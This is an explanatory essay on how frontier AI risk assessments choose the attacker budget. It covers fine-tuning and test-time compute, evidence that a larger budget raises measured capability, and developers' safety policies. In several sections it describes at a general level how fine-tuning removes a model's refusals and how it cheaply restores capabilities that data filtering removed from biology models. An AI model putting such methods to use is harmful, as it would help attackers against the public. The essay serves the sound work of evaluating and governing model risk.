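# Who should set the attacker budget in frontier model risk assessment

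## What is the attacker budget, and what does choosing it decide?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, usually test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, mainly with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A pre-release risk assessment consists of this testing and the decision it informs about whether and how to release the model. Testers give the model written questions and multi-step computer tasks, ask experts to probe it for dangerous help, and sometimes run trials comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it.

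The attacker budget is the money, computing power, data, skill and time that a risk assessment assumes an attacker will spend on drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model. Every assessment makes some assumption about the attacker, even if nobody writes it down. If testers assume a small budget, they test lightly, and the model may look safer than it would be if a determined attacker had it.

Developers turn test results into decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by then. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the policies as nested if-then commitments,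 in which crossing a lower threshold might lead a company to admit only verified users and crossing a high one might rule out public release. Some thresholds already specify an attacker. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for instance, sets its "High" level for biology at meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. That wording specifies what the novice knows, but not who prepared the model the novice uses or how much money they had to do it.

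### Fine-tuning, and who can do it

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training a finished model further on new data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish two ways an attacker could use fine-tuning: to train away a model's refusals, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise decline, or to strengthen a particular skill, such as biology or hacking. When a developer or tester does this to its own model to estimate what an attacker could achieve, the practice is called malicious fine-tuning.

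Fine-tuning, careful prompting, outside tools and repeated attempts are all forms of elicitation, the technical work meant to bring out the most a model can do in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without this work, testers may seriously underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve. This failure is usually called under-elicitation.

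What an attacker can do through fine-tuning depends on how they get access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company also can't see what people do with the weights after release. They therefore want testers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, rather than by the released version's score, which they consider a poor guide.

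A closed model stays on the company's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API, running the training on data the customer supplies. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early formal treatment of the attacker's training budget, distinguishes this case from one in which the attacker holds the weights and can alter the architecture, the training objective and the way the model runs. An attacker using a hosted service can buy only what the company offers, and the company can watch usage and close accounts. But Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through fine-tuning services too. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* accordingly lists a new fine-tuning API among the changes that could justify retesting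 a released model.

A third route is theft. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one, and avoids the cost of training, for which 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* gives estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. But the theft has to succeed first, and the research organisation RAND grades would-be thieves on five levels of operational capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that scale from weights to the know-how behind them. Google DeepMind reasons in its 2025 policy, which Zhang excerpts, that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. An assessor who worries about stolen weights should therefore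 assume a capable attacker with a fine-tuning budget to match, unless the thief leaks the weights to everyone.

Because models can be leaked or re-released, the person who pays to fine-tune a model may not be the person who uses it to cause harm. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. An assessment may therefore need to assume a professional team's budget even when a novice causes the harm in the risk scenario (a described path by which a model could lead to serious harm).

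### The parts of a budget

People often state the budget as a sum in dollars. Seven things have to be settled before a tester can act on it.

| Part | What an assessor has to state | Why a sum of money does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power the attacker can spend on training | Money buys this part most directly |
| Data | What training material the attacker has or can make | Good data on a dangerous subject can take expert work to build |
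| Machine-learning skill | Whether the attacker can run and repair a training process | An unskilled team wastes most of the compute it buys |
| Subject knowledge | What the attacker already knows of biology, hacking and so on | It decides which of the model's answers the attacker can judge and use |
| Time | Days, months or years of preparation | Extra spending shortens some steps and leaves others as long as before |
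| Access to the model | Chat, API, hosted fine-tuning, or the weights themselves | The developer's release decision largely determines it |
| Test-time compute | How long the model may work on a task, and how many attempts it gets | Some real targets allow only one attempt |

A dollar figure alone is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. In OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary with seven figures' worth of compute, technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and the ability to collect data in the dangerous field. They note that building some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Without that expertise, the same spending would produce a weaker model.

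Zhang lists six attributes of an attacker, which overlap with those in the table and add organisation and physical infrastructure. Zhang also describes two example attackers. The first is a radicalised graduate microbiologist with less than $1,000, a shared university laboratory and between one and six months. The second is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, some fluency with AI tools, little knowledge of its target and at most a week. The group is far stronger if attackers are ranked by money, but different tests would reveal a danger in each case. Zhang would check whether the model helps the microbiologist to plan, using people with real expertise as stand-ins, and whether it fills the group's gaps in knowledge quickly enough to matter.

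The time limit deserves particular scrutiny, because testers usually have less time than attackers. The AI Security Institute describes tiers of testing that range from a few days for the lightest to several weeks for the most intensive. Zhang cites data on terrorist plots in the United States, about three quarters of which took more than 20 days to plan and at least a quarter more than 95. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a method for judging help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, instructs graders not to mark an attack plan down for being terse. The teams writing the plans worked under time pressure, while a real adversary might have weeks or months.

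With test-time compute, the measure of success can depend on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a Princeton study, counts only first-attempt success where an action leaves a permanent trace, because the attacker gets one chance. Elsewhere it counts success within several attempts. The study plots performance against cost, so a reader can look up the result for any compute budget. Wei, one of the researchers, calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" measure of the attacker's scope in *The “Bubble” of Risk*. That seems a fair explanation of why dollar figures persist.

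### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has promised to hold back any model that scores 60% or more on its test of a dangerous skill. It runs the test on the same model three times, each time after a different amount of fine-tuning.

| Spending on fine-tuning before the test (invented) | Score | Against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Below |
| $10,000 | 55% | Below |
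| $1 million | 63% | Above |

The model, the test and the threshold are the same in every row. The developer releases the model if it assumes a $10,000 attacker and holds it back if it assumes a $1 million attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model is the same.

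A rough description of the attacker is not enough to settle the decision. Suppose the score rises four points with every tenfold increase in spending between $10,000 and $1 million. It then reaches 60% at about $180,000. Zhang's "moderate" tier of financial capacity runs from $50,000 to $1 million, and over that range the score rises from just under 58% to 63%. The phrase "moderately resourced attacker" therefore covers budgets that lead to opposite verdicts.

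The developer could skip the costly fine-tuning and add a safety margin to allow for whatever the test may have missed. With a margin of five points, the $10,000 result would reach the threshold, and with fifteen, even the untouched model would. Tse and colleagues recommend something similar for open-weight releases, which they would treat as dangerous at a lower measured level of capability. Some readers may object, but I think of the margin as a budget in another form. A fifteen-point margin equals the gain from $1 million of fine-tuning here, and the developer can learn that only by fine-tuning this model or a similar one.

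Assuming a larger budget can also be a mistake, because testing against an attacker who does not exist can keep a useful model from people who would benefit from it. The budget also has a useful upper limit, because an attacker rich and skilled enough to train a comparable model from scratch gains little from the one being assessed. Both Wallace and colleagues and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* set their attacker's resources below that point.

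### Four choices inside one

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) requires the decision-maker to state the adversary model, the test budget, the proposed action and the uncertainty they will accept. In practice, setting the budget involves four choices, which different bodies could make.

Someone has to decide which attackers a risk assessment covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the actor, the technique and the likely damage. The choice of actor matters because attackers start with different capabilities. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares these capabilities to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. Choosing which actors to cover requires knowing who is trying to do harm and taking a view on which risks the public should bear.

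Assessors then need to state the attacker's resources as numbers. Zhang proposes that they set these numbers before the test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial, and says they can give a range where they are unsure. A label such as "well-resourced" would let the tester decide what it means after seeing the scores.

Turning the attacker's resources into a test procedure is technical work that involves considerable judgment. Testers might use only prompting tricks to represent a basic attacker, but fine-tuning and systematic search to represent an expert. Zhang asks whether five attempts per task or a hundred better reflect an attacker's time and money. Testers don't have to spend $1 million and three months to represent an attacker who has both, since a developer's own training tools may get further for less. Two competent testers could therefore start from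 the same stated attacker and get different scores.

The last choice is who checks that the tester carried out the procedure, and how. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and records how often the procedure elicits it. If the procedure never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds that a new model has the capability by only a tenth when the procedure elicits it 10% of the time, but by nine-tenths when it does so 90% of the time. Outsiders often struggle to check any of this because, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report, they tend to get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

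### The candidates

The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the provider, has the weights, the training tools and the staff, and today it usually makes all four choices. An external evaluator, which RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, defines as separate from the developer, could run the procedure or check it. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate advanced models and can draw on national-security information that companies lack. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can write a common way of describing attackers and testing against them, but cannot by itself make anyone follow it. A regulator or legislature can make any of the four choices binding or leave them with whoever makes them now. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, as *Common Elements of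 Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds.

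## How much does the budget change what a test finds?

Spending more on a test can raise a model's score a lot or hardly at all, depending mostly on the task. Researchers know this best for test-time compute, because testers can raise the limit without retraining the model. For fine-tuning, the evidence is a handful of experiments that each used at most a few hundred dollars of computing.

### Raising the cap on test-time compute

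Testers usually measure test-time compute in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches a cap. Caps keep tests affordable but make failures ambiguous, since a model that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more tokens than usual. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Each attempt allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and up to 999 submitted answers. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised its work and continued from the summary. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in only five of those attempts was it told whether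 each answer was correct. The team also included AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, capped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, which brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
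| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. This adjustment is rough, because some of the usual budgets are estimates and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, but it matters for TerminalBench, which gained little over its usual budget mainly because that budget was already close to the cap. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same work, starts from 1 million tokens instead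 and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Readers who each saw only one of these figures could easily draw opposite conclusions.

In the cybersecurity tests, scores were still rising at token caps that few testers use. One test consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

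AISI had already seen signs of this in March. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The two organisations warn that their samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that they couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

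An average run at AISI's 50-million-token cap cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. The criminal group in Zhang's example has at least $50,000, enough for about 5,000 average runs. But testers have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable estimate, so a cap of a few million tokens tends to reflect what they can afford across a whole suite. That may be much less per task than an attacker with a single target would spend.

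### Whether newer models gain more

AISI's July post shows that a larger budget can raise a model's measured time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on its cyber tasks, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million cap, that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the cap had led AISI to underestimate both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

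The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. Tasks that take a person a minute used thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks used millions, and week-long tasks used billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that only newer models have a chance of finishing.

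McFadyen and colleagues compared generations task by task on six of the benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. They also gained less from extra attempts. When the team split a fixed budget across ten short runs, three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath than with one long run. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The advantage of newer models seems to come from how they use a long, uninterrupted run.

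### When the choice of budget matters

Let S(B) be the score at budget B. Two budgets give different verdicts only when the threshold falls between their scores, as with the invented 60% threshold. If S(B) has flattened, the two scores are nearly equal, so few thresholds can fall between them. On HealthBench, a 25-fold difference in token budget would change the score by a fraction of a point, so the choice of budget would hardly matter.

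The cyber results have a different shape. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, the score at budget B is S(B) = a + g × log10(B), where a is a constant and g is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. Two people whose budgets differ by a factor of k will get scores that differ by g × log10(k). AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In that case g is about 18, or a little over five points per doubling. If the developer had set its threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and any tester who stopped below that would report that the model was under the threshold.

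On a logarithmic curve, going from $10 to $100 adds as many points as going from $100,000 to $1 million, as long as the relation holds that far. Very small test budgets are therefore the hardest to defend, because the tester could have removed much of the error for little money.

The gains from a larger budget may shrink as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports results for four agent systems, which are models set up to work through tasks on their own, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across that range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in budget produced a smaller improvement than the one before. Extending a straight line from low-budget runs would then overstate what an attacker with a large budget could achieve. AISI lists forecasting high-budget results from low-budget ones as an open question.

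A flat curve can also come from the way the test was run. HealthBench scores barely changed with extra tokens within one run, yet when McFadyen and colleagues spread the same total over ten separate runs, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Whether that helps an attacker depends on whether they can tell which of the ten answers is good. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points with feedback on which answers were right, and about 9 without it. Someone testing an attack on software usually finds out quickly whether it worked, but someone following advice about a laboratory procedure may not.

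Time limits can distort results in a similar way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two harnesses, the programs that let a model act on a computer, and finds that one scored much higher than the other with OpenAI models at the default time limit. Most of the gap closed when the time limit was longer. The lower-scoring harness needed more time to reach nearly the same score, so a tester who used it at the default limit would have underestimated the models.

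Even within cybersecurity, the effect of budget on results varies by task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on an offensive benchmark rose with spending, but more expensive runs on a defensive benchmark did not necessarily score higher. An assessor can't assume that the relationship between budget and success on one task will hold for a similar task.

Irregular suggests finding a natural stopping point by tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go into runs that were already going to fail. A thief who wants a profit has a reason to stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a terrorist who needs one success has much less reason to, so the method suits profit-driven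 scenarios better.

### What small fine-tuning budgets have achieved

The best-known low-budget result comes from a Princeton paper, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, and is only partly about fine-tuning. The paper's imagined attacker had eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker's agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model. On 36 held-out tasks from a competition for high-school students, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%.

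Rewriting the prompt after each failure, which uses compute at test time, worked best. The team also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs, which improved its performance on tasks it had not trained on. But methods that prepare the agent before an attack needed more compute, since the attacker has to collect practice tasks and check whether each change helped. These methods matter most when the attacker gets only one try. The $36 figure therefore shows that small budgets can matter, but it doesn't measure the effect of spending $36 on fine-tuning. The team also deliberately excluded outside data and expert help.

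O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data protects a model against fine-tuning. They removed text related to dual-use biology, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. Their attack used 305 million tokens of text and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, but the filtered models still did poorly on questions about the removed subject. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred.

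The team found that this attack was larger than any in the related work they surveyed, but it used only 34 chip-hours. That is roughly $150 at about $4.50 an hour, the rate that the Princeton figures imply for the older H100. The attacker OpenAI considered for gpt-oss had a seven-figure budget, several thousand times more. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attacks by a hobbyist but weak evidence about attacks by a well-funded team.

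Factors other than money also limited the attack. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or in combination, held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in its context. They point out that an attacker who can find such text could often read it without the model, so the model may add little.

Filtered capabilities have proved easier to restore in models of biological sequences than in these language models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a test on Evo2-7B, a DNA model whose developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning restored the missing capability in less than one hour on a single H100. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein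 Language Models*, studied protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering worked better in larger models and cost more to undo, but even for the largest model, undoing it cost about $80 of H100 time. In October 2026, AISI similarly called filtering in open-weight protein models effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

About $80 was enough to restore a protein model, while about $150 was not enough to restore a language model. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments measured different abilities and, as Maiwald and colleagues note, the attacker needs relevant data as well as computing. But the results suggest that the same budget can make an attacker strong in one domain and weak in another.

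### The five-to-twenty-times estimate

In 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that elicitation could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five to twenty times, and credited this only to "research". The numbers almost certainly come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed techniques for improving trained models, including fine-tuning, prompting and tool use.

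These techniques can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore above 20, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

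Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques had gains above five and some had gains above 20. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so the actual gains could be larger. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following but no gain on many other language tests. The team ran no experiments of its own and had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

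The figure is out of date. It describes models and techniques from 2023 and earlier, and developers now build some of those techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, into training. Multiplying a 2026 model's training compute by five or 20 is therefore not a sound way to estimate what an attacker could reach. The finding that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training is more useful, because it explains why people who could never build such a model can still afford to change one. AISI's newer studies report points and hours rather than training compute, so they don't provide an updated multiplier. They also show how much the gain varies from task to task, which is a reason to distrust any single multiplier.

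### From tokens to training

The argument about thresholds carries over to fine-tuning unchanged. What doesn't carry over is the shape of the curve.

AISI found that performance rose fairly regularly across a wide range of token budgets, with the largest gains where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. Fine-tuning results so far look more like jumps than a steady rise, and attackers may run out of good data before they run out of money. A few hundred training steps are enough to undo most safeguards, and more spending after that may add little. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed near their starting level for 10,000 steps, but the experiment can't show whether a million-dollar budget would have changed that. On HealthBench, performance stayed flat up to several hundred times the usual budget.

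An attacker pays for test-time compute on every attempt but pays for fine-tuning only once, no matter how many people then use the fine-tuned model.

Spending on training and spending on running the model also interact. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, under a fixed limit on the length of each answer. On hard mathematics, the training improved accuracy within the limit but reduced how much the model gained from more compute afterwards. The Princeton team saw something similar when it fine-tuned its hacking agent for longer. That version did better on a single try at the practice tasks but worse when it had many tries, because its answers had become less varied. A fine-tuned model can therefore be more dangerous than the original at a small token budget and less dangerous at a large one, so a tester looking for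 the worst case would need to run both at several budgets.

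## How do developers set the budget now?

Developers set their own attacker budgets, mostly through their published safety policies, which describe the testing effort in words. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of twelve policies included a promise to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. None of the seven passages METR quotes contains a figure for fine-tuning, whether in dollars, chip-hours or weeks of work.

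### What the policies promise

The table compares five companies. Anthropic's row uses the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The other rows use the text that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Testing effort promised | Attackers named in its biological thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed method; the company argues its case in a risk report every three to six months | People with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
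| OpenAI | Enough to match the adversary in its threat model, with fine-tuning if it will release the weights | Novices with a basic technical background; for novel threats, experts | The CEO or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" supporting software and other additions | Actors with low to medium resources | METR quotes no named decision-maker |
| Meta | Tools that a particular attacker might use, with costs as an optional factor | From small low-skilled cells to groups with extensive resources | A leadership team |
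| G42 | Prompting, fine-tuning and tools, enough to avoid underestimating the model | Someone with introductory biology | A board of four senior staff oversees risk assessments |

OpenAI promises always to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, but whether testers fine-tune it further depends on how the company plans to release it. It gives the release of weights as an example of when to do so, so a model that stays on the company's servers may not be fine-tuned further. In the version of its policy that applied until February 2026, Anthropic instead told testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, and to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less. Under that wording, testers had to consider a thief's budget even if the company never released the weights or sold fine-tuning.

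Microsoft accepts that its testers may use fewer resources than an attacker would, and asks them to extrapolate from their results to what the attacker could achieve. That is sensible if scores rise steadily with resources. But AISI still considers forecasting results at larger token budgets an open problem, and fine-tuning scores have seemed to jump rather than rise steadily, which a tester can't predict from a small run.

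Meta comes closest to discussing money. It says it may consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. This can lower its estimate of the risk, because an attacker who can't afford one step can't complete the scenario. Google DeepMind aims to match the systems people are likely to build with its model, which may be weaker than the strongest system a determined attacker could build. The passage METR quotes doesn't mention fine-tuning.

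G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have placed clearly below that threshold. G42 thereby adopts whatever attacker budget the other organisation assumed, perhaps without knowing what it was.

In each policy that names a decision-maker, that person or group works for the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, where the company chooses which attackers to consider. The CEO or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other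 companies' models already pose.

Outsiders have a small formal role at Anthropic. The company must get an external review if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and its redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the CEO.

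### Anthropic's 1% rule and what replaced it

Anthropic once set a numerical budget. The first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. A model belonged at the third level, ASL-3, if it could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and operating on its own. A model also qualified if it could do either after extra post-training work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost".

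Anthropic's 1% limit made the attacker budget part of the threshold. If a model became dangerous after extra work at 0.5% of its training cost, Anthropic would treat it as dangerous already. The limit covered more than fine-tuning, because Anthropic defined post-training techniques as the best elicitation methods it knew of, including prompting, tools and supporting software. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly train away a model's refusals within that budget. Refusals therefore did not affect whether a model reached ASL-3, although they still counted among the safeguards for releasing it.

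Anthropic expected misuse risk to rise first from non-state attackers, including hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies. It left states, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, to higher safety levels.

One percent of the estimated training costs quoted earlier would have been about $780,000 for GPT-4 and nearly $2 million for Gemini Ultra. Both sums are close to the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed two years later. They would also have covered most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

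If the budget is a percentage of training cost, the assumed attacker has ten times as much to spend when the next model costs ten times as much to train, even though terrorist groups have no more money than before. Conversely, the budget shrinks if a developer finds a cheaper way to train an equally capable model. The argument for a percentage is that fine-tuning a larger model costs more, so a fixed share keeps the amount of retraining roughly constant. A percentage is therefore a reasonable measure of how much further training can change a model, but a worse measure of what a particular attacker can afford.

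The 2023 policy also set a test-time budget for its tests of autonomous replication. Each attempt at a task could use about $1,000 of computing, which Anthropic chose to match the cost of eight hours of a human expert's work. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The five example tasks could have cost up to $50,000 in total, although Anthropic planned to stop runs that were clearly failing. The allowance per attempt was more than 16 times the cost of the most expensive run in AISI's 2026 experiments at 50 million tokens.

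#### October 2024

Anthropic dropped the 1% rule in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how later research might improve the model's results. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It also dropped a numerical safety buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. The company stopped asking its board to approve a fixed set of tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often.

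The same month, Anthropic reported on its first year under the old rules in a log of updates on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun tracking such gaps. Both techniques are cheap, so the shortfall had little to do with money, and setting a budget doesn't ensure that testers try every technique it would cover.

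The old wording made the omission easy to recognise because it required the best techniques the company knew of. A promise to match adversaries' expected efforts leaves more room for argument, because someone could reply that the adversary wouldn't have used the technique either, though that would be hard to believe of step-by-step prompting.

#### From 2025 to 2026

By May 2025, Anthropic's policy asked researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". It listed fine-tuning and expert prompting among the resources a realistic attacker might have, but did not say how much of either.

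Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic has revised it four times since. The July version gives no figure for fine-tuning and sets no minimum. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks for strong arguments for safety and requires its regular risk reports to describe the threat models, the evidence and the company's reasoning.

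Anthropic comes closest to setting an attacker budget in a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities. Anthropic adds that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors. The footnote is more specific than anything in the elicitation passages METR quotes from other companies. But the money is for the whole weapons programme, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it the team would spend on changing the model. A team that spent $2 million on fine-tuning and one that spent nearly all its money on laboratory work would both fit this description.

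The safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry do cover modified models. Under these recommendations, a developer whose model reaches the novel-weapons threshold should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or altered weights. That argument would require some estimate of what attackers could do to the weights. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because pausing while others continue may leave the world less safe.

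In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi says flexibility is the fundamental principle of the rewrite and argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had already dropped its promise on the attacker budget in 2024, so version 3.0 continued an earlier change. Anthropic had a serious reason for that change, because a number chosen in 2023 could easily have missed newer and cheaper methods of attack. But nobody outside the company can now compare its effort with a figure it announced before seeing the results.

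Anthropic acknowledges that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this on a voluntary basis. Anthropic also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's Senate Bill 53.

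### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

The most detailed public account of a developer choosing an attacker budget is OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, published on 5 August 2025. In it, Wallace and colleagues thought that earlier assessments of open-weight models had a basic flaw because developers reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would retrain the model before using it.

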